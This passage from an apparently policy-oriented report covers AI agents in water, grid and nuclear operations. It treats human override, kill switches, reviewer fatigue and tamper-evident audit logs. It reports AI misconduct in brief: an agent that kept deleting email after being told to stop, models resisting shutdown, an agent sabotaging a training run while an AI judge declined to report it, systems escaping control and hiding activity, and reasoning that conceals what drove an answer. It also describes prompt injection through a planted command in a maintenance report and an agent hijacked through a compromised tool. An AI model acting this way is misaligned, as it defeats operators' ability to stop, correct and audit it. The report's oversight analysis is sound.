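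The policy was reasonable, but companies found it hard to predict how much analysis would satisfy the NRC. Oconee in South Carolina became the first US plant to install a fully digital protection system, after its owner withdrew one application and the NRC reviewed another from 2008 to 2010. Diablo Canyon in California applied in 2011 and received approval in December 2016, when its owner was already planning to close the plant. Other companies kept repairing their existing equipment. This also left plants less safe than they could have been, although the effect is difficult to measure because nobody records the accidents that better equipment would have prevented.

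The NRC has since made upgrades easier. In May 2018, it clarified when a plant could make lower-risk digital changes without prior approval. That December, a new review process allowed the agency to approve a design before the company had finished building and testing it. The Waterford plant in Louisiana used this process to replace a set of protection computers, and the review took a little over a year. In May 2023, the commissioners widened the 1993 policy so that a company can use estimates of risk to justify other safeguards or, in some cases, a design without a second automatic system.

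Regulators of AI agents face the same trade-off. If utilities cannot tell what evidence a regulator will accept, they may keep worn-out controls or use an agent without reporting it.

### AI and autonomous operation

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have not written binding rules specifically for AI. They apply their existing rules, some of which strictly limit who or what may control a reactor. In the United States, only people with an NRC licence may manipulate the controls that directly change a reactor's power. People may use other equipment that could affect the power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed person at the controls. This requirement for prior approval has been binding for decades. Conventional automatic controllers operate within these rules, but an LLM agent that chose its own way to change the power would be hard to fit into them.

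The NRC's AI strategy, published in 2023, describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, AI gives people information, and at the second it helps them decide. At the third it makes decisions under human supervision, and at the highest it acts without human intervention. The agency uses the levels to plan its work, and they do not authorize any use of AI. Current uses are mostly at the bottom of the scale. For example, Diablo Canyon's staff use a generative AI tool to search technical documents.

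Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals and expects companies to justify how they meet them, so it can consider an AI system without first writing a special rule. In a trial it reported on in 2023, the office and other experts worked through two hypothetical uses of AI, including controlling robots that handle radioactive material. A company would still have to make a convincing safety case for a real system.

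Canada's nuclear regulator delayed the Darlington plant around 1990 while specialists checked the reactor shutdown code line by line against a mathematical description of what it should do. The code was difficult to approve even though it was small and fixed, and nobody could check an LLM in the same way.

In September 2024, the three regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear work. The regulators recommend judging a system by how much autonomy it has and how serious its failure would be. They also accept that developers cannot yet reliably estimate the probability that an AI component will fail. Where an AI failure could have severe consequences, the rest of the plant therefore has to keep them tolerable, as a conventional protection system does when an ordinary controller fails.

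New reactor designs may test this approach first, because some developers want to run small reactors remotely or with very few staff. The NRC has created a separate licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53, which its emergency-planning rules cited by August 2026. A May 2025 executive order also required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due in November 2026, so older requirements may change too. The NRC's October 2024 draft of Part 53 offered simpler staffing rules if developers could show that a plant would stay safe in an accident without human action. They would qualify through the reactor's physical design and protective features, regardless of what software ran it day to day.

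## Human override: what it means and when it works

Most proposals for AI agents rely on a person to step in, whereas some reactor designers try to make human action unnecessary in an accident. Human override includes four powers: approving an action beforehand, stopping the agent, taking over from it, and undoing what it did. A utility can easily have one of these without the others.

### Four powers at a water utility

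Suppose that at 2 a.m. the water utility's agent misreads a maintenance report and decides to cut the chlorine set point from 0.8 to 0.1 milligrams per litre.

Under prior approval, the change waits until someone agrees to it. A reviewer who spots the mistake can reject it before it affects any water, but good changes have to wait too. If the river turns muddy overnight and the agent correctly asks for more chlorine, the dose stays the same until the reviewer wakes up and approves the request.

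Stopping the agent does not undo its last action, so the controller will keep holding chlorine at 0.1 milligrams, the last set point it received. A stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her email anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests. Because a typed command may not be enough, the utility needs a switch that cuts the agent's connection to the controllers.

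An override transfers control of the dose from the agent to either a person, who types in a value such as 0.8, or the fixed control loop that ran the pump before. A person taking over needs current readings, working controls and enough practice to use them.

Undoing an agent's action is the hardest part of an override. Staff can restore a disinfection set point in seconds, but by then poorly disinfected water is in the tank and perhaps in the pipes. They can add chlorine, flush the mains and tell households to boil their water, but they cannot take back what people have already drunk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work against agents that take irreversible actions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered whether they could undo an action when deciding whether to permit it. Utilities could sensibly do the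 same, and require prior approval mainly where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

### What existing texts ask for

The strongest requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concern stopping a system. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article does not require anyone to approve an infrastructure agent's actions beforehand. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act allows fully automated operation. The Act also leaves "safe state" undefined, which matters for infrastructure such as a water plant, which does not stay safe for long with its chlorine pump stopped.

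California's SB 833 focused on prior approval, backed by real-time monitoring, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. The final version did not mention a stop control, a fallback or a way to reverse an action. It made an exception where prior approval was "substantially disruptive". Staff at an agency using that exception could have watched an agent make a mistake without any guaranteed means of stopping it.

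The OT principles from CISA and its partners give their strongest guidance on how humans take over from AI. They advise infrastructure operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to set thresholds for when to stop using an AI that performs badly, and to include in their emergency procedures ways to bypass or replace it.

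| Power | AI Act, Article 14 | SB 833, final version | OT principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Not required for infrastructure | Required unless "substantially disruptive" | Advised where AI actively controls equipment |
| Stopping | Required, into a safe state | Absent | Advised, through a bypass |
| Taking over | Limited to overriding an output | Absent | Advised, by conventional automation or by hand |
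| Undoing | Limited to reversing an output | Absent | Limited to restoring systems from a backup |

### Whether a person has time

Stopping an agent or taking over from it only helps if it happens soon enough. Counting from the agent's mistake, staff must detect the problem, decide what to do and act, and their action must then take physical effect, all before the harm occurs:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) < *t*(harm)

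*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of losing control of an AI system. The paper studies a hypothetical AI company whose agents write its code, and concludes that delays in monitoring and intervention can cause otherwise effective controls to fail.

Suppose the water utility's agent stops adding chlorine altogether. The treated water sits in a well-mixed tank that holds eight hours' supply. Ignoring the chlorine that is used up in reactions, the concentration after *t* hours is

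*C*(*t*) = 0.8 × e^(−*t*/8)

The level falls to the legal floor of 0.2 milligrams per litre after about 11 hours. An alarm set at 0.5 sounds after 3.8 hours. If staff need 30 minutes to decide and 10 to act, and the restored dose takes another 20 to raise the level, they fix the problem within 4.8 hours, about six hours before the level would have reached the legal floor.

If the tank holds only half an hour's supply, the level reaches the floor in 42 minutes. The alarm sounds after 14 minutes and the response still takes an hour, so staff are about half an hour too late. The agent, the alarm setting and the staff are the same in both cases. A second sensor just after the dosing pump would detect the fault within minutes and probably help more than urging staff to respond faster.

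A power grid can leave far less time. When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* ÷ (2*H*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the fraction of generation lost, and *H* is the energy stored in spinning machines, measured in seconds of full output. If an agent's mistake disconnects 5 per cent of generation on a 50-hertz grid where *H* is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz per second. At that rate, it would take about three seconds to reach 49 hertz, where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. Other power plants normally slow the fall automatically, but control-room staff would barely have had time to read the alarm. Boeing assumed that pilots would counter a fault in the 737 MAX within about four seconds, which was too optimistic even for people with their hands on the controls.

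When grid events happen too fast for people to respond, people have to exercise their authority in advance. They can limit how much generation the agent may shift at once and install protection systems that act automatically. Sharma and Pursiainen assign balancing in milliseconds to full automation within fixed constraints, and keep human approval for slower, high-consequence work such as restoring service after a failure. A single rule for the whole power sector would work poorly, because the same company may use one agent to balance the grid and another to review tomorrow's maintenance requests.

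### How many actions one person can review

Prior approval avoids the race against physical harm, but it takes up staff time. If an agent proposes 400 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 hours

of work every hour. The utility would need four reviewers on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 takes about 17 employees, before holidays and sickness. Few utilities would buy an agent on those terms.

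The usual answer is to review fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If one action in 20 met that standard, a single reviewer would have three minutes for each. But a person or other software must sort the actions first, and a dangerous action labelled routine would go through without human review.

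The amount of review also depends heavily on how good the agent is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A regulator could not use the agent's accuracy alone to predict the staffing a utility needs.

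Sending more actions to a human reviewer can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The reviewer who gets 500 tires and starts approving by reflex, so the safest approach is to send only some actions for review.

A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss their cumulative effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose the agent asks 12 times to lower the chlorine set point by 0.05 milligrams. Each request looks harmless, but together they take the dose from 0.8 to 0.2. The reviewer would need to see the total change, or approve a plan with a minimum dose that the controller enforces.

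### How well people oversee automation

Even with enough time, people are worse at overseeing automated systems than the law tends to assume. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. When a company automates the routine work and leaves a person to handle the failures, that person loses the practice needed to handle them. Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997 that vigilance fades when people monitor automation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In 1999 Skitka and colleagues found that people cross-checked less with automation present and followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

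Recent studies of AI agents have found much the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

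Anthropic was arguing for replacing its permission requests with the classifier, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. People guarding a real water supply would presumably be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

In one set of usage data, users approved 97 per cent of an agent's individual permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently do read plans, which suggests that human review works better there than on individual requests. However, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, which it may not be.

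Yan tested 113 people who worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. People who first wrote their own standing rules blocked about 40 per cent, mostly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Both groups felt in control. Some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, and most people allowed an unrequested call to confirm a flight, so the study probably overstates how often people let through something they would regret.

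Mistakes that look like good work are even harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only one of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

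Advanced programmers in the study fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a water utility's best reviewer is someone who knows water treatment. The result also makes Bainbridge's point more worrying, because reviewers gradually lose the experience they need when an agent does the routine work.

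Better displays have so far helped less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new design, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. The collection contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a person prevented one.

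None of these studies tested control-room staff, who have more training than paid testers and more to lose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying on artificial checking tasks. But the same weakness appeared among flight simulator users in the 1990s and appears among programmers today, so it would be surprising if utilities were immune. A law that requires a person to approve each action will produce approvals much more reliably than scrutiny. Approval can add some protection for a few important decisions, but a utility should not count on it to catch errors when there are many actions to approve.

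### Should people always win?

Laws about override usually assume that when a person and an automatic system disagree, the person should prevail. Aviation rejected that assumption for collision warnings after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002.

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a DHL cargo Boeing with two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic and moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephones. A German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call Zurich but could not get through.

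At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both aircraft, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system called for a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend and then said the Boeing was on the Tupolev's right when it was on the left. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

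Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual followed clear FAA guidance to obey TCAS. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, called the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted those rules differently. There had been an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people came within about 35 feet of each other after a controller contradicted TCAS, according to Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*.

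The BFU reasoned that a TCAS instruction must take priority because the system issues one only when every other way of keeping aircraft apart has failed, and consulting the controller could use up the time left. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

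Pilots follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS over air traffic control because it does one narrow job with fixed logic and went through long trials. It is comparable to a protection system, such as the device that cuts off a chlorine pump when the dose is too high. Its priority does not justify letting an LLM agent overrule control-room staff.

Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement. Under IEEE 603, the standard that American regulators adopted for protection systems, control-room staff must be able to start a protective action by hand, using as little equipment as possible. Once a person or the automatic system starts the action, it must run to completion, and returning the system to normal takes a separate, deliberate step. Staff can therefore always shut the reactor down, but cannot cancel a shutdown halfway because one reading looks reassuring. The rule does not prevent every bad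 decision, since the staff at Three Mile Island were still able to cut back emergency cooling after it had started.

Operators should be able to stop an AI agent easily but disable safety protections only with difficulty. If someone disconnects a dosing agent without good reason, the utility loses a few hours of efficiency, provided the fallback works. If someone wrongly disables the high-chlorine cut-off, people could be poisoned. One person should therefore be able to disconnect the agent with a single action. Disabling the cut-off should require two people and a stated reason, and it should switch back on automatically after a set time. The agent should have no access to the cut-off.

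A safe shutdown is harder to define for water treatment than for a reactor, because too little chlorine is also dangerous. If a faulty sensor triggers the chlorine cut-off, the utility will send out undisinfected water until someone resets it. Staff need a quick way to reset it, for example after two of them have tested the water by hand.

### Who holds the switch

Control-room staff, the agent's vendor and the government could each have the power to stop the agent, but each would stop something different. Staff can disconnect the agent from one plant. The vendor can shut down the model, but this may affect every customer at once, and the vendor's engineers cannot see what the plant is doing. The government can order the staff or the vendor to act, or try to cut off the computers that run the agent.

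*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut electrical power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. The report sets out six increasingly drastic responses and explains how each could fail.

| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
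|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre company | The company refuses or nobody can reach it |
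| Force network companies to cut it off | Network companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Backup power is a practical obstacle to forced shutdown. In two recent events, it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a forced shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

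Their report concerns systems that have already escaped control, which is a much harder problem than a bad set point. A water utility owns its pumps and controllers, so it can cut the agent's connection at its own end without finding or switching off the computers that run the agent. The agent would keep running but have nothing to control. This works only if the utility knows every route the agent has into the plant. Cutting a cable or a network gateway is safer than cancelling the accounts that staff know about.

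Someone on duty must also have clear authority to override the agent. When Carlucci and colleagues examined what leading AI companies publish about their controls, they found that the companies named who could expand the use of a model but not who could reduce it. They could not tell whether the companies had assigned that authority internally. A utility should give the authority to the shift supervisor, who should not need permission from management or the vendor and should not face discipline for a stop made in good faith. It can still be useful for vendors and governments to have the power to stop agents if many utilities have the same problem. But whoever can remotely stop agents at thousands of plants can also cause thousands of simultaneous handovers, so attackers would want that power.

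### When removing the agent is dangerous

Disconnecting an agent can cause an accident if the plant is not ready to run without it. For example, while an agent runs a chlorine pump, the fixed control loop that used to set the dose may still be calculating in the background. If the agent holds chlorine at 0.7 milligrams for hours while the loop's set point is 0.8, the loop's integral term, which adds up the difference over time, keeps growing. When staff switch the pump back to the loop, it immediately doses far too much chlorine. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the idle loop so that its output matches what the pump is actually doing, a technique called bumpless transfer.

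Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. If staff disconnect an agent after three of the five switching steps needed to rearrange the lines on a local grid, the grid may be in a state that nobody planned for. For such tasks, the stop procedure needs a rule for what happens next, such as having conventional software return the lines to their earlier arrangement.

The most subtle danger comes from a capable agent, which may run the plant closer to its limits than the old automation could, with a lower tank level or a smaller reserve of generation. If the agent then fails, the fallback takes over in conditions it cannot handle. The utility should therefore let the agent operate only in conditions from which the fallback can recover, even if that gives up some savings. Google did something similar when it kept its data-centre cooling system within a narrower range than necessary.

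The fallback must also be independent of the agent. If both need the same internet connection or cloud provider, one outage disables both. If a vendor shuts down a model that hundreds of utilities rely on, a shared emergency crew cannot cover them all at once. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that people should be able to fall back to lower levels of automation, with the most detailed control available when a fault requires it. At the water utility, staff might take back control of only the chlorine pump and let the agent keep scheduling maintenance.

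Few organisations seem to have practised any of this. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a study of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 whose organisations had agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an AI incident. The sample is tiny and did not focus on infrastructure, but the gap between having a rule and rehearsing it is familiar from older technology.

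A useful drill would disconnect the agent without warning the staff on shift, sometimes at night, and run the plant on the fallback for at least a day. Staff should separately time how long it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do, act, and see a physical effect, then compare the total with the time they would have before harm occurred. Some drills should use a simulator to give staff false readings and several alarms at once, conditions that Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX left out.

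Staff also need regular shifts without the agent, because drills once or twice a year will not preserve everyday skill. One eight-hour shift a month takes up about 1 per cent of the year, so the water agency whose AI application saves about $100,000 a year would lose roughly $1,100 in savings and need extra staff time. If staff cannot keep the plant within its limits during those shifts, the utility should reduce what the agent controls until they can.

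## Audit logging: what a record must show

After staff disconnect a faulty agent, they need to know what it did before they can safely reconnect it. They should be able to find this in the audit log, which can record the agent's actions, inputs and reasons. Investigators can learn different things from each.

### Actions, inputs and reasons

When the agent misread a maintenance report at 2 a.m., it cut the chlorine set point from 0.8 to 0.1 milligrams per litre. A record of actions lists each command, when the agent sent it, which equipment received it and what permission the agent used. Investigators can use this record to rule out a broken pump and work out which water was poorly disinfected, but not to tell whether the agent made a mistake or someone tricked it.

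An audit record must include the model version and the agent's inputs, including the readings, documents and instructions it received. Suppose an agent at a utility shuts down the wrong pump after reading a maintenance report. If the report contains a planted command, the utility has been attacked, but if it is an ordinary report about a different pump, the agent misread it. Other utilities can use the model version to check whether they are running the same software.

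A record of reasons is the text in which an LLM works through a problem before acting, often called its chain of thought. For example, an LLM might write, "The report lists this line as out of service, so it needs little chlorine." This text quickly gives investigators a possible explanation, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

A good record of actions can still omit who was responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions after the July 2026 breach, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), but OpenAI had to identify the models as its own.

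### Logging, monitoring and reporting

Logging stores evidence, while live monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it runs. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or other companies what went wrong. Grid companies in North America must report a cyber incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable. The EU's AI Act gives providers at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

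A utility can keep good logs and still fail to review them. The owners of the Salem nuclear plant, for example, had a record of the breaker failure but restarted the reactor without understanding the failure. Rules that require operators to keep logs should therefore also require them to read the logs after anything unusual. A data feed to a regulator, such as the American nuclear industry's emergency link, cannot replace a log.

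### A minimal record of one event

The table shows what the water utility could record when its agent changes the chlorine pump's set point.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 02:07:31, from the plant's shared clock |
| Agent identity | Dosing agent 1, using its own credential |
| Model version | Vendor's exact version number, with the agent's settings and standing instructions |
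| Inputs | Chlorine 0.79 mg/L; flow 212 litres per second; stored copy of maintenance report 4471 |
| Tool call | Write chlorine set point for pump 3: 0.10 mg/L (previously 0.80) |
| Authorisation | Standing permission to adjust dose, granted by the operations manager on 2 November; no individual approval |
| Result | Controller accepted the command; set point read back as 0.10 mg/L at 02:07:32 |

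The agent needs its own identity in the logs because a shared account would make its commands look like an employee's. CISA and its partners advise giving AI systems log identities distinct from user and machine identifiers.

The authorisation field should name the permission and who granted it. An investigator could not tell from "Authorised: yes" whether someone had approved the specific change or had merely given the agent general access months earlier. DeBardeleben similarly recommends preserving an action's context and authorisation along with the action.

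The record should take the result of each action from the equipment, not from the agent's report that the action succeeded. That report could mislead staff, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

This record covers one event but, as with prior approval, some harmful behaviour is visible only across several. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step may be permitted, but together they could leak confidential data. Entries therefore need a shared job number so that investigators can put the steps back in order.

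### Making alterations visible

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it after an accident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two together, and *H* is the hash function.

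A toy version calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 37, adding the set point in hundredths of a milligram, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The first calculation uses 1 as the previous fingerprint. Someone might later change the second entry from 0.10 to 0.70 to make the agent's mistake look harmless.

| Entry | True set point | Original fingerprint | Altered set point | Recalculated fingerprint |
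|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 117 | 0.80 | 117 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 351 | 0.70 | 411 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 106 | 0.80 | 332 |

An auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 411, but the log contains 351. If the culprit changes 351 to 411, the third fingerprint no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Tampering is easy to hide with the toy function because many set points share a fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

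Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The utility can detect this if it sends the latest fingerprint (32 bytes for SHA-256) to an outside body every hour. If entries made before the last copy were changed, the log would no longer match that copy, but newer entries could still be rewritten unnoticed.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged or show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a faulty sensor reported 0.79 milligrams, the chain preserves the wrong number.

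The best way to prevent missing entries is to log commands on the agent's only route to the equipment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs, so another program has to write the entries anyway. A gateway between the agent and the controllers could record each command before passing it on. If the gateway could not write to the log, it would refuse the command and hand control to the fallback. Protection systems should bypass the gateway so that a full log disk cannot block an emergency shutdown.

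Investigators can also compare the agent's log with the historian, the plant's separate database of readings. If the set point changed at 02:07 and the log has no entry for that time, either the agent didn't make the change or the log is incomplete.

### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. For infrastructure, the Act largely leaves open which fields a record must contain. Its only detailed list is for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the times of each use and the people who checked the results.

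Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep these logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A company that supplies only the underlying model may be neither the provider nor the user of the high-risk system, so its records of what the model received could fall outside both duties.

The mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American grid are more specific but concern security. CIP-007 requires companies to log successful and failed logins, failed access attempts and malicious code on important systems. They must keep logs from the most important systems for 90 days where technically feasible. They must also keep evidence of compliance for three years, but this can be proof that they set the system to retain logs rather than the logs themselves.

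An agent could log in once and change 100 set points, and only the login would have to be logged. Another standard, CIP-010, requires a record of the software versions installed on important systems, but this would not cover a model running on a vendor's servers. CIP-015, which companies must start meeting in 2028, comes closer because it requires monitoring of traffic inside control networks.

| Text | What to record | How long to keep it | Protection of the record |
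|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to risk and operation | At least six months | No specific rule for logs |
| CIP-007 | Logins, failed access, malicious code | 90 days | Covered by general access controls |
| CIP-015 | Network data linked to unusual activity | Long enough to investigate it | Must prevent unauthorised deletion or change |
| OT principles (guidance) | Times, inputs, outputs and a distinct AI identity | No set period | General security advice |
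| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (guidance) | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning, decisions and actions | No set period | No write access for agents; human approval before deletion |

The most useful provisions on what records should contain and how they should be protected are therefore in voluntary documents. The mandatory retention periods can also be too short for physical damage that develops slowly. If an agent's changes to water chemistry gradually corrode pipes, a utility may notice only after it has lawfully deleted the records.

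### Why agents are hard to log

An agent that acts 400 times an hour and draws on 200 kilobytes of text each time produces about 1.9 gigabytes of data a day, or 700 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Finding the important entry is harder than storing the data, because agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. A utility can keep the short action records in fixed fields, store each document once and link to it. It could then keep the action records for years and delete bulky inputs sooner, unless an incident occurs. The law should allow revisions to the list of fields, because the first mandatory list for flight recorders barely grew for decades.

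When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, the evidence of what happened is spread across their logs. A planning agent might ask a maintenance agent which tanks are in use, then pass the answer to a dosing agent from another vendor. If the maintenance agent wrongly reports a tank as empty, the dosing agent's log shows a sensible response to the information it had. Kaptein and colleagues argue that some violations arise from the interaction between agents, even though each agent stayed within its permissions. Their paper offers a framework and no experiment, but the problem follows directly from splitting a job between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unified logs of exchanges between agents and a record of each grant of authority, with an expiry time. At a plant, the infrastructure operator should own the combined log, because each vendor sees only its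 own part.

A hijacked agent can produce entries that look legitimate. The Australian guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then has the agent approve payments under its trusted identity. The log correctly shows a valid credential and permitted actions, which delays detection. To find the cause, investigators need the tool's output as well as the agent's command. If the attacker instead stole the credential and used it directly, comparing the plant's log with the vendor's would reveal commands with no matching request to the model.

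Using another AI system to search the log creates its own risk. DeBardeleben recounts simulated Anthropic experiments in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. The reviewer should therefore differ substantively from the agent, and people should also check a sample of the log.

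Detailed logs are also valuable to attackers. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams have lasting value to adversaries and that pressure or flow readings can reveal what an organisation is doing. Keeping the full log at the plant and sending only cryptographic fingerprints outside limits the exposure, but the utility should add random data to each entry before fingerprinting it so that outsiders can't identify short entries by guessing them and comparing fingerprints. Logs also record when staff approved an action and how long they took to respond. If managers use these details to punish honest mistakes, staff will have a reason to work around the system. Aviation regulators faced this problem with cockpit voice recordings.

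Finally, investigators may be unable to reproduce what the agent did, because an LLM's output varies randomly. They can still learn from running the same model on the logged inputs many times. If it cuts the chlorine in 30 of 100 runs, and in none after they remove the maintenance report, the report almost certainly contributed. This method works poorly for rare errors, since 100 runs will usually miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000. It is impossible if the vendor has retired the model, so the utility's contract should guarantee access to old versions for as long as the utility keeps the logs.

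### How far to trust written reasoning

Reading the agent's explanation would be much quicker than running experiments. Researchers have tested such explanations by planting a hint that should influence a model's answer, then checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. Models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

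The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also finds reasoning that leaves out important parts of a decision.

Results vary widely between models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether their answers changed. Most models' answers rarely changed, which suggests that they depended little on the written steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, 74 to 88 per cent of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent were necessary on a medical task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models give a more faithful account of their reasoning than other models do, but one that is far from perfect.

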